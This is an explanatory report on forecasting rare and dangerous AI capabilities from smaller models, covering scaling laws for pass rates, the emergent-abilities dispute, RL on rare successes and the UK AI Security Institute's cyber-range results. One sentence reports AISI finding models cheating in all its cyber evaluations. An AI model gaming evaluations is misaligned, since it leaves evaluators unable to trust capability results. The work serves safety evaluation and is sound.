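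The assumption that one answer dominates is doubtful for programming, where many different programs can pass the same tests. Hu and colleagues give this as a reason to sample answers instead of calculating the probability of a reference solution. The assumption that L₀ is zero also conflicts with later evidence. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues fitted a similar law to the Pythia models, an open family with up to 12 billion parameters. For single attempts at school mathematics problems, the fitted −ln of the success rate had a floor of about 2, which would keep the success rate from exceeding about 14%. The floor disappeared when the models had about 100 attempts per problem.

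### Forecasts for a model with 2.4 billion parameters

Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models, one on code and the other on a mixture of code and ordinary text. The models in each series ranged from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, had nearly the same proportions, and were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers fitted the law to the six smaller models and used it to forecast the largest model's performance.

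The experiments used three sets of tasks. HumanEval has 164 Python problems, each with automatic tests. The other two, Date Understanding and Emoji Movie, come from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. In Date Understanding, the model has to give a date described in words, and in Emoji Movie, it has to name the film that a row of emojis describes.

The researchers made the forecasts in two ways. The simpler method fits a single curve to the average success rate, and the other fits a separate curve to each problem, because success rates rise at very different speeds on different problems. On one HumanEval problem, the success rate rose from 0.4% in the smallest model to 80% at 1.5 billion parameters, while on another it rose from zero to 0.8%. An average of the two mostly reflects the easier problem, and it flattens out once the models solve that problem reliably.

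| Task and training data | Measured rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from separate curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.990% | 6.550% (9% too high) | 5.987% (0.05% too low) |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% (21% too high) | 4.40% (3% too high) |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% (9% too high) | 0.352% (2% too high) |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% (9% too low) | 0.311% (19% too high) |

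The 0.05% deviation in the paper's abstract is the best of the four results. Some of that accuracy is probably luck, because even with 1,600 attempts per problem, chance could move the measured rate by up to about 0.8% of its value. For the separate curves, Hu and colleagues also used the loss on a reference answer where the small models had too few successes to fit a curve.

The largest model was also only 1.6 times the size of the next largest, and took about 2.5 times as much computation to train. So these tests show that the curves are smooth over a short distance, but they only weakly support longer forecasts.

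Very low pass rates can also include successes that have nothing to do with ability. Hu and colleagues removed 9 of the 50 films from Emoji Movie because their titles were common words, such as "It", which a model could write by accident. Success on these films hardly depended on model size. For the same reason, PassUntil doesn't suit multiple-choice questions, where guessing succeeds about 25% of the time.

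### Abilities that grow faster than the law

Hu and colleagues then tried eight tasks in which the model has to copy an unusual pattern from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, the line bent downwards as the models grew, meaning that success rose faster than the law allows. They call this *accelerated emergence*. On the other three, one or both of the two smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points for a reliable curve. (Whether abilities that seem to appear suddenly are a product of the way researchers score them is a separate dispute, which the next section takes up.)

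Acceleration makes the forecast too low. In the worked example, if α doubles above 0.4 billion parameters, the success rate is 8.3% at 1.6 billion parameters instead of the forecast 1.6%, and 41% at 6.4 billion instead of 8.3%. A developer relying on the forecast would still have early warning from the small models' success rates that the ability exists, but would expect the larger models to be much weaker than they are.

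One common explanation for sudden improvement is that a task needs several steps that must all go right. Hu and colleagues prove that this would bend the line in the opposite direction. If each step follows the law, early progress comes from the easy steps, and the hardest step later limits it, so a forecast from small models would be too high.

They suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for solving a task, and that the best one at a given size determines the model's success rate. Suppose an old mechanism produces the rates in the worked example, while a new one succeeds once in 10 trillion attempts at 0.1 billion parameters, 0.012% of the time at 0.4 billion and 6.7% at 1.6 billion. Each mechanism follows the law exactly. At 0.4 billion parameters, the new one raises the overall success rate by only about a tenth of its value, which an evaluator would hardly notice,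 but by 1.6 billion it produces most of the successes.

A curve based on two mechanisms fitted the data better than a straight line, but it also has more adjustable parameters. Hu and colleagues call their test of the hypothesis superficial. They fitted curves to the results on these tasks but didn't forecast them.

Other work also found many tasks that don't follow a simple law. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed published data and found a close fit to a linear law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network, instead of using a fixed formula, to continue the accuracy curves of 66 tasks. The network's average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a logistic curve.

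### The forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI had already published a much longer forecast, though with few details. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted GPT-4's results on part of HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It registered the predictions before training had finished. The law was

−(mean of ln pass rate) = α·C^(−k),

where C is the computation used in training and k is a fitted constant. For one problem this has the same form as Hu and colleagues' law, with computation in place of parameters.

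The mean of the logarithms gives hard problems much more weight than an ordinary average does. If a model solves one problem every time and another once in 10,000 attempts, its average pass rate is 50%, but the mean log pass rate corresponds to 1%.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its prediction of GPT-4's performance was very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as accurate for the others, except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI also said that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, performance had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

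The choice of problems limits how much an evaluator can learn from this forecast about very rare successes. The logarithm of a zero pass rate is minus infinity, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once. That rule would exclude any task the small models have never solved, as is usual with dangerous capabilities.

PassUntil's stopping rule could help here, with a different formula. Van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, show that if the first success comes on attempt K, then

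−(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(K − 1))

is an unbiased estimate of ln p, however small p is. (If K is 1, the estimate is zero.) The standard error for one problem never exceeds 1.28, a factor of about 3.6 in p, and it shrinks as the evaluator averages over problems. So a single success per problem, which gives a badly biased estimate of p, is enough for an unbiased mean log pass rate. A limit on the number of attempts would bring back some bias.

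Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues later tested how far ahead such forecasts can reach, using Pythia's results on 128 school mathematics problems. To forecast the pass rate of the model that used the most compute, they needed smaller models within a factor of about 100 of its compute for pass@1 and pass@100, and within a factor of about 30 for pass@10,000. The error in −ln of the pass rate then settled at around 10% for pass@1 and pass@100. When the pass rate is 0.001, an error of that size puts the forecast pass rate off by a factor of two.

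### Models trained with reinforcement learning

All these laws describe models trained to predict text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) describes such models' long reasoning before they answer as another axis of scale, alongside model size and training data size. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore have very different success rates, but a law based on N alone would predict the same rate for both.

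Several researchers have instead used the success rate before RL to predict the result afterwards. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) proposes using pass@k at large k to predict which version of a model will do best after RL. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that models with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. In tests of factual recall, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that RL gave models a clear advantage with up to 64 attempts per question, but that the advantage shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. This suggests that RL had mostly made rare correct answers common. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns, however, that when a question has few possible answers, a model given many attempts can get it right by chance.

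Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied how rare a success can be before RL fails to learn it. They trained small models on a text game in which a key usually opens a chest, but the player should switch to another tool after the key has failed twice. By controlling the training games, they could make this switch as rare as one in 23,000 decisions.

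The RL method has the model make a group of N attempts at each problem and rewards attempts that do better than the group's average. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from that group. The expected number of successful groups is the chance that at least one attempt in a group switches and succeeds, added up over all the groups in the training run. Across 400 runs, the model learned to switch in about one in ten runs when this number was 10, half when it was 35, and nine in ten when it was 80. In further tests on models with 1.3 to 85 million parameters, size made no detectable difference.

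If one attempt in 10,000 switches and wins, and each group has 16 attempts, 35 successful groups take about 350,000 attempts. RL can therefore learn a behavior that a test of 100 attempts would almost certainly miss. The threshold of 35 is specific to this game and training method, so it doesn't transfer to large models, but the calculation shows why a tiny success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the planned training run.

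Runs also tended to learn the switch for all nine of the game's rules or for none. In one set of 210 runs, 138 learned it for none and 53 learned it for all nine. When the switch was too rare, RL cut its probability by a quarter to a half. But with four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before. A success rate that falls early in RL is therefore weak evidence that the ability won't appear later.

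Evidence from larger models is less encouraging for forecasts about particular tasks. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared 18 RL and related training runs of two 1.5-billion-parameter models. On competition mathematics problems that the starting model solved less than about 10% of the time, the starting success rate was only weakly correlated with later improvement (0.19 for one model and 0.29 for the other). Independent runs from the same model led to improvement on largely the same problems, so randomness in training doesn't explain the weak correlation. The two models, though equal in size, mostly improved on different problems, with a correlation of 0.25.

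The final success rate, which is what matters for a dangerous capability, was easier to predict than the improvement. The best predictor of improvement in a new run was improvement in an earlier run from the same starting model, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.34. An evaluator might therefore learn more from a version that has already had some RL than from a series of smaller models. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives laws that relate performance to the amount of computation spent on RL, and that amount could replace N in such a forecast. But Duan's study covers only problems that the starting model had solved at least once, usually in 256 attempts, so its success rates were hundreds of times higher than the one in 100,000 that PassUntil was designed to measure.

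## Using the probability a model gives to a correct answer

PassUntil requires a success, which takes about 100,000 attempts when the success rate is one in 100,000. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so an evaluator who already has a correct solution can avoid these attempts by giving the model the task and the solution, then reading off how likely it was to write each token. Jones and colleagues used this calculation for their fixed harmful sentences. The studies in this section used it, or a model's average loss, to predict ability at harmless tasks such as school mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions.

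### A lower bound from one pass

As in importance sampling, the probability P(y*) that the model writes a reference solution y* exactly is the product of its token probabilities. The success rate p also includes every other successful output, so

p ≥ P(y*).

One pass through the model gives the probability of each token in a correct answer, given the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer with no sampling noise, however small it is. This is a lower bound on the model's chance of success, and an evaluator with several solutions can add their probabilities to get a tighter bound. Different token sequences can also produce the same text, and their probabilities can be added too. Hu and colleagues point out that GPT-4's tokenizer can build the string "123" from at least three different sequences.

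The bound holds only when the model samples directly from the probabilities that the evaluator recorded. If users run the model at a lower temperature, which favours likely tokens, the evaluator must recalculate the bound. At temperature zero the model always outputs its most likely token, so the probability of any given solution is either 0 or 1.

The bound can be extremely loose. If a solution has 500 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 95%, the probability of the whole solution is 0.95⁵⁰⁰, or about seven in a trillion. The same model might solve the task half the time by writing other solutions with different variable names, comments or methods, in which case the bound is too low by a factor of about 70 billion.

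The probability of a reference solution can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose a second model gives 99.9% to 499 of the tokens and one in a million to the other, which expresses the idea that every solution needs. Its probability for the reference solution is about six in ten million, more than 80,000 times the first model's. Yet it succeeds only about once in a million attempts, because it almost never produces that idea. The first model succeeds half the time, and its probability for the reference solution is lower only because it is unsure about the wording.

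The evaluator needs some measured success rates to turn a reference probability into an estimate of p. Hu and colleagues measured both quantities on programming problems that their small models sometimes solved, fitted a curve relating them, and used it to estimate success rates on problems with too few successes to measure directly. They stress that the loss on a reference solution doesn't determine the success rate on a single problem. The method also assumes that hard problems follow the same curve as easier ones, which nobody can check until a model starts to solve the hard ones.

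Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues fitted such a relationship for the Pythia models:

−ln(pass@k) = ξ + K·(−ln G)^κ,

where G is the average probability of the reference solutions and ξ, K and κ are constants fitted for each k. On school mathematics, the constants hardly changed even when the fit used only models with about 100,000 times less training compute than the largest. The constants in a law based on compute settled only when the fit included models within a factor of about 30 to 300.

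Stable constants did not improve the forecasts much, though. The two laws had similar errors, with the one based on reference solutions slightly more accurate for small k and slightly less accurate for large k. On harder competition problems, the exponent κ was stable over only about a 100-fold range of compute. The formula also requires the larger model's G, so a forecast made before training that model has to predict G first. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues say it isn't obvious why the likelihood of one solution should track the pass rate so well when a problem probably has very many solutions.

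### The dispute over emergent abilities

If the probability of a correct answer rises steadily as models grow, an evaluator could predict a dangerous ability while ordinary test scores are still zero. Whether the probability rises steadily is part of a dispute that began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

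*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps come from how the tasks are scored. Suppose a task needs 20 correct tokens in a row and errors are independent. The table shows what happens as models improve.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
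| 60% | 8 | 0.004% |
| 80% | 4 | 1.2% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but scores on a test that credits only perfect answers stay near zero and then jump. A small test set makes the jump look sharper because it records a success rate of 0.004% as zero.

They tested this explanation on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored only exact answers, the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly as models got larger. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of tokens that needed correcting, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model gave exact answers more often than chance.

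"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reports that more than 92% of the emergent abilities an earlier researcher had labelled by hand on BIG-bench appeared under two scoring rules: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only if the right option has the highest probability. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

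Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also created a sudden jump on purpose. They took small image classifiers whose accuracy rose gradually with size and gave credit only for classifying every image in a group correctly. With this scoring, the classifiers seemed to gain the ability suddenly as size increased. This is good evidence that scoring can produce sudden jumps, though it doesn't prove that scoring produced every published case. They say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

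Hu and colleagues replied that evaluators care about exact success, and that a smoother score doesn't explain why exact success suddenly rises. This objection is strong for dangerous tasks, where an attacker with four of the five characters of a password is still locked out. An evaluator also can't work out the success rate from the smooth score. If a model gets an average of one token in five wrong on five-token answers, its success rate could be 0% if every answer contains exactly one mistake, 33% if the errors are independent, or 80% if a fifth of the answers are entirely wrong and the rest are perfect.

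In their own experiments, they kept the strict score and increased the number of attempts. Success then followed a predictable curve on three sets of tasks, but rose faster than the curve on five of the eight pattern-copying tasks described in the previous section. On those five, the extra attempts removed the apparent jump from zero, but the later growth was still unpredictable.

Hu and colleagues agree with the other group that coarse measurement hides small models' successes, and both groups found nonzero success rates when they measured more finely. They disagree about whether a smooth score can replace the strict one. It can't in a safety test, because harm usually depends on complete success, but it can show that a model is improving while the strict score is still zero.

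Later work found abrupt changes that the choice of score doesn't explain. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, still saw a jump on two multiple-choice benchmarks when they scored models by probability. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a finding by Du and colleagues that abilities appear once a model's loss falls below a threshold, and that the threshold remains under continuous scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length, changed abruptly together. A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases but not all. An evaluator therefore can't rely on the probability of a correct answer rising smoothly before every new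 ability appears.

### From answer probability to accuracy

On a multiple-choice test, a smooth rise in the probability of the right answer may not produce a smooth rise in accuracy. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) identified where this relationship fails in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They tested five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated, for each question, how closely a model's score tracked its training compute.

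Calculating accuracy starts with the log probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation between this log probability and compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Converting the log probability to an ordinary probability doesn't change the ranking of the models, so the rank correlation stays the same.

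The next step divides that probability by the total probability of all the available options. After that, only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. Converting the result to a Brier score made little further difference. Converting it to accuracy, which records only whether the correct option had the highest probability, weakened the correlation again. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

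The probability a model gives to the right answer doesn't determine its score on a multiple-choice question, mainly because the score also depends on whether any wrong option has a higher probability. A model that gives 40% to the right answer and 20% to each of three wrong ones answers correctly, but it fails if it gives the remaining 60% to a single wrong answer. Larger models also tend to give more probability to the wrong options, presumably because they have learned what a plausible answer looks like. Suppose a small model gives 0.001 to the right answer and 0.0005 to each wrong one, while a larger model gives 0.01 to the right answer and 0.02 to a tempting wrong one. The larger model gives the right answer ten times as much probability, but it scores 0 and the small model scores 1.

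For any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong answers varied by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong answer separately, but don't know whether that would work.

This problem matters less when someone can make many attempts at an open-ended task. A user who samples 10,000 answers and can recognise a good one doesn't need it to be the most likely answer. Their chance of success depends only on the total probability of correct answers, which is at the predictable end of the chain.

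### Predicting tasks from general loss

Developers would prefer to skip the reference solutions and predict ability from a model's average loss on ordinary text, which they measure anyway. The evidence for this approach is mixed. Lourie and colleagues found no simple law on 28 of 46 tasks, where performance was noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, or rose and fell. The choice of text used to measure loss could also reverse a comparison. On a conversational question-answering test, one training dataset looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

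The relationship between loss and capability is more reliable when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss then corresponds to capability even across changes in model size, architecture and tokenizer. But developers rarely train a new model on exactly the same data as the old one. The relationship also has exceptions in specialised fields. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that loss kept falling as chemistry models grew, but their performance on practical tasks varied widely.

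Predicting loss first may not be a useful step in forecasting accuracy. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and compared two ways of forecasting benchmark accuracy. The two-step method used compute to predict the loss on the answers, then used that loss to predict accuracy. The direct method predicted accuracy from compute, using a law of the same form as those in the previous section. The direct forecasts had an average relative error of 2.0%, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-step method. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the first step that grow in the second.

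Answer probability closely tracked average benchmark accuracy in their models, which shared one training recipe, so the weak correlations on single questions don't rule out good forecasts for a whole benchmark. However, their fits used only models that scored at least five percentage points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. This excludes the whole range in which success is rare. Their forecasts also went no further than 6.7 times the compute of the models in the fit.

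The token probabilities contain more information than their average. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, passed worked solutions through 18 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The solutions came from three strong open models, and some were wrong. For each token, they recorded statistics such as whether it was the model's top choice and how uncertain the model was. They combined these statistics to rank the models on hard mathematics, science and programming benchmarks that they had not used to choose the combination.

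| Basis for the ranking | Average rank correlation with true performance |
|---|---|
| Loss on web text | 0.36 |
| Likelihood of a worked solution, weighted by the expert model's probabilities | 0.33 |
| Best single statistic | 0.54 |
| Three statistics combined | 0.78 |
| All 80 statistics combined | 0.81 |

The statistic they selected most often was how frequently the model's top choice matched the solution on rare tokens. This makes sense if rare tokens tend to carry the important steps while common ones only connect them. In a separate test, forecasts based on these statistics had about half the error of other methods in predicting accuracy later in training, over an 18-fold increase in compute.

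The approach looks promising for tasks a model can't yet complete, since a model may recognise a crucial step that it would rarely produce unaided. But a rank correlation of 0.81 shows only which models are probably better, so an evaluator can't use it to determine whether the best one succeeds once in a hundred attempts or once in a million. Evaluators also need known scores on related tasks to choose how to combine the statistics.

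### Finetuning a model to reveal an ability early

Snell and colleagues finetuned weak models on examples of a task and found that this made them beat chance at an earlier stage of pretraining. More examples moved that point earlier still. By measuring how it moved, they could estimate when a model without finetuning would acquire the ability with only a few examples in its prompt.

They described accuracy with a line that is flat and then rises:

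accuracy = A·max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the floor and E is the loss at which accuracy starts to rise. With D finetuning examples, E follows

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C.

After fitting the constants to the finetuned models, they set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

Snell and colleagues fitted their method to partly trained versions of a model with 3 billion parameters, which scored at or near chance without finetuning. They checked the predictions against versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value. They then removed the strongest models from the fit to see how early the method would still have worked.

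| Benchmark | Warning, as a multiple of training compute |
|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 4.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.9 |
| Grammar (CoLA) | 2.3 |
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 |

This gives only a short warning. If developers increase training data in proportion to model size, quadrupling the compute only doubles the model's size. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's programming results from models trained with a thousandth of its compute, but only on problems that the smaller models sometimes solved.

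Snell and colleagues also tested their method on a difficult programming benchmark on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved between 0.04% and 0.16% of problems. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no model large enough to check. They don't know whether finetuning brings out an ability the model already has or speeds up its development. They warn that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

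### Applying these methods to hazardous tasks

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. If an evaluator inserts the reference answer immediately after the question, the result is the probability that the model gives that answer without reasoning. To include the reasoning, the evaluator has to sample many chains of thought and average the answer's probability over them. This helps when the model reasons well but is uncertain about the final answer, but much less when the reasoning itself is the hard part. If one chain in 1,000 finds the right method and the other 999 confidently reach a wrong conclusion, nearly all of the average comes from that one chain, so the evaluator needs about as many samples as they would to count correct answers.

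Tools cause a similar difficulty, because the probability of an agent's whole run includes the chance that every tool returns the same output as in the reference run, and even a single timestamp could differ. Long runs are a bigger problem. If the model writes 10,000 tokens, each with a probability of 99%, the run has a total probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. This is still a valid lower bound on the agent's chance of success, but it isn't useful when the agent might succeed half the time. An evaluator could score only a few crucial commands, but would then be measuring one planned route, as in the milestone method.

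Patel and colleagues' method needs only the text of the expert solution, so the expert can be a person or a closed commercial model. But it also requires the tested model's probability for every token of that solution, which outside evaluators usually can't get. The tested model's developer could run the calculation for them, but the evaluators would have to hand over the solution and trust the result.

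Safety training can also lower the probability that a model gives to a dangerous solution, even if the model is capable of producing it, because the model has been trained to refuse. In this case, the separate token probabilities are more useful than their product. If the first five tokens have a combined probability of one in 10,000 and the rest are as likely as they were before safety training, the low total mostly reflects refusal. If the technical steps are unlikely even in the version without safety training, the model probably can't do the task. Safety training may also lower the probability of the technical steps, which would make refusal and inability harder to tell apart. Finetuning on a few examples could test which is the cause, but it produces a model that is more likely to comply with harmful requests and perhaps more capable of harm.

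A high probability can mislead too, because the model may have memorised the solution. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suspected that one of their model families behaved unusually because its training data contained benchmark questions. Reciting a published attack is dangerous in itself, but it doesn't show that the model could devise a new one.

This method requires someone to write and store a correct solution. For a hacking test, the solution may be a working attack on a simulated network, which is safe to store if the weakness exists nowhere else. For a biological weapon, a complete and correct protocol would be among the most dangerous documents an evaluator could hold, and every model developer who needed it for a test could also leak it. Evaluators could more safely use harmless tasks that need similar skills, or score a few short facts instead of a whole protocol, but either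 approach would measure only part of the ability.

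## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges: partial progress before full success

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, runs *cyber ranges*, which are simulated company networks that a model has to take over. AISI can safely test working attacks on them and records how far each attempt got before it failed. The results concern success at a hard and dangerous task, not unwanted outputs. Some models never finished and others finished every time, so the results can show whether partial progress came before full success.

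The range with the most results, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps spread over about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the model starts with access to the network, which contains deliberate weaknesses. Nobody defends the network, and setting off alerts carries no penalty. Most attempts had a budget of 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

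A second range, "Cooling Tower", includes the kind of computers that control industrial equipment. The hardest, "Zero Energy", has stronger security and no deliberate way in.

### Results on The Last Ones

AISI published its first range results, for seven models, in March 2026. The table starts with the fuller set of results in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April, when a model first completed the range. The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In July, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The US standards agency NIST gives Kimi K3's average number of steps, and TechInformed reports the model's one completion.

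| Published in 2026 | Model | Completions | Mean steps out of 32 | 95% interval for the completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 (10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 each | at most 16 | 0% to 26% |
| April | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 of 5 each | at most 16 | 0% to 45% |
| April | GPT-5.4 | 0 of 10 | at most 16 | 0% to 26% |
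| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | 0% to 26% |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 | 7% to 65% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | curve only | 7% to 65% |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | curve only | 26% to 88% |
| July | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 | 0.3% to 45% |

The intervals are exact Clopper-Pearson intervals, one-sided where every attempt failed. AISI published some averages only as curves, but its April text ranks Opus 4.6 second, so the other models in that group averaged no more than 16. The four models with five attempts also had 10 or 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens.

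Ten failures are too few to rule out a small chance of success. If Opus 4.6 took over the network in one of every 20 attempts on average, it would still fail ten times in a row 60% of the time. Lowering the 95% upper bound on its success rate to 1% would take 299 attempts, all failures, and cost about $25,000 at $85 each. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 2,995 failures and about $255,000. The same number of attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost only about $3,600, since AISI puts a full run of that model at $1.19.

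The completions don't establish that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and had three completions in total, all three would belong to the same model 21% of the time. The two versions of Mythos Preview are even harder to tell apart, because equally good models would show a gap as large as 6 completions to 3 more than a third of the time.

Cheating, as well as sampling error, can make these counts wrong. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone has to check how a model reached a step before counting it.

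### Did the average rise first?

Across model generations, partial progress came before full success. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, got further than Opus 4.5 from the previous November, completing half the steps on average but never finishing. Mythos Preview followed in April and did finish. Opus 4.6's results therefore gave about two months' warning to anyone who had them immediately, and about one month to anyone who relied on AISI's first publication.

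Mythos Preview's higher average is weaker evidence of steady progress than it looks. Its ten runs averaged 22 steps, or about 220 in total, and the three completed runs account for 96 of those. The other seven averaged about 18, only two more than Opus 4.6. Most of the rise from 16 to 22 therefore came from the completions themselves and couldn't have been used to predict them. Similarly, Kimi K3's average falls from 17 to about 15 without its one completed run.

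Opus 4.6's average alone is very weak evidence about its completion rate. A completed run counts as 32 steps, so if the mean is 16, at most half the runs finished. But it's possible that none did, because the mean is also 16 if every run stops at step 16. Only a mean above 31 would prove that some run had finished.

To say more, a forecaster has to assume something about the steps. The simplest assumption is that the model passes each one with the same probability q and stops at its first failure. The mean number of steps is then

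q + q² + … + q³²,

and the completion rate is q³². A mean of 16 gives a q of about 95.3% and a completion rate of 22%. At that rate, ten straight failures would happen about 9% of the time, so Opus 4.6's results don't rule it out. A forecaster could reasonably have concluded that the next good model might well finish, without being able to say how often.

The same formula gives 46% for Mythos Preview, which completed 30% of its attempts, and 25% for Kimi K3, which completed 10%. Over the 30 attempts by these three models, it predicts about nine completions, but there were four. Some of that shortfall may be chance, but we would also see it if a few steps were much harder than the rest, or if runs often used up their tokens late in the attack.

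### When one step blocks the rest

Suppose step 17 is very hard and the other 31 steps are equally easy. The table shows how the average and the completion rate change as a model improves.

| Chance of passing each ordinary step | Chance of passing step 17 | Mean steps | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 10.6 | 0.02% |
| 98% | 0.1% | 13.5 | 0.05% |
| 98% | 50% | 18.5 | 27% |

The first improvement raises the average by about three steps, but the model still almost never finishes. The second raises it by five, and the model finishes a quarter of its attempts. A forecaster who saw the average rise from 10.6 to 13.5 could not have predicted when the model would get past step 17, because progress on the earlier steps gives no information about that step. Separate pass rates for each step, as in Google DeepMind's milestone method, would at least show which step was stopping the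 model.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, is a real example of an average that stops rising. On average it reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11. It then stalled and finished about level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI points out that the curves can't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for one step or because it can't keep a long plan going. The forecast depends on which it is, since a model that lacks one skill would get past the stall by gaining it, while trouble keeping a long plan going would probably limit the model on later steps too.

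Cooling Tower shows how quickly a model can get past an obstacle that had stopped it. In April, Mythos Preview couldn't complete the range. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office computers. By May, a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts (95% confidence interval 7% to 65%). AISI's warning was sound, but it came only about a month before this result, and no new model release marked the change. A developer who tests one version and deploys a later one could miss a jump like this.

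### The effect of the token budget

A model can also fail because the evaluator stops it too soon. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had only 10 million, so their zeros don't show what they would have done with more. Both models are much older, though, and probably would have failed anyway.

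For the same reason, many short attempts can't replace a long one. A hundred million tokens is enough for one full attempt or ten attempts of 10 million each. Mythos Preview finished 30% of its full attempts, but ten short ones would almost certainly all have failed. The formula for the probability of at least one success in k attempts doesn't help here, because its input is the success rate of a short attempt, which is close to zero.

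*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, found that across many smaller hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the average success rate. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so if the trend continued, the success rate would reach about 35% at 100 million.

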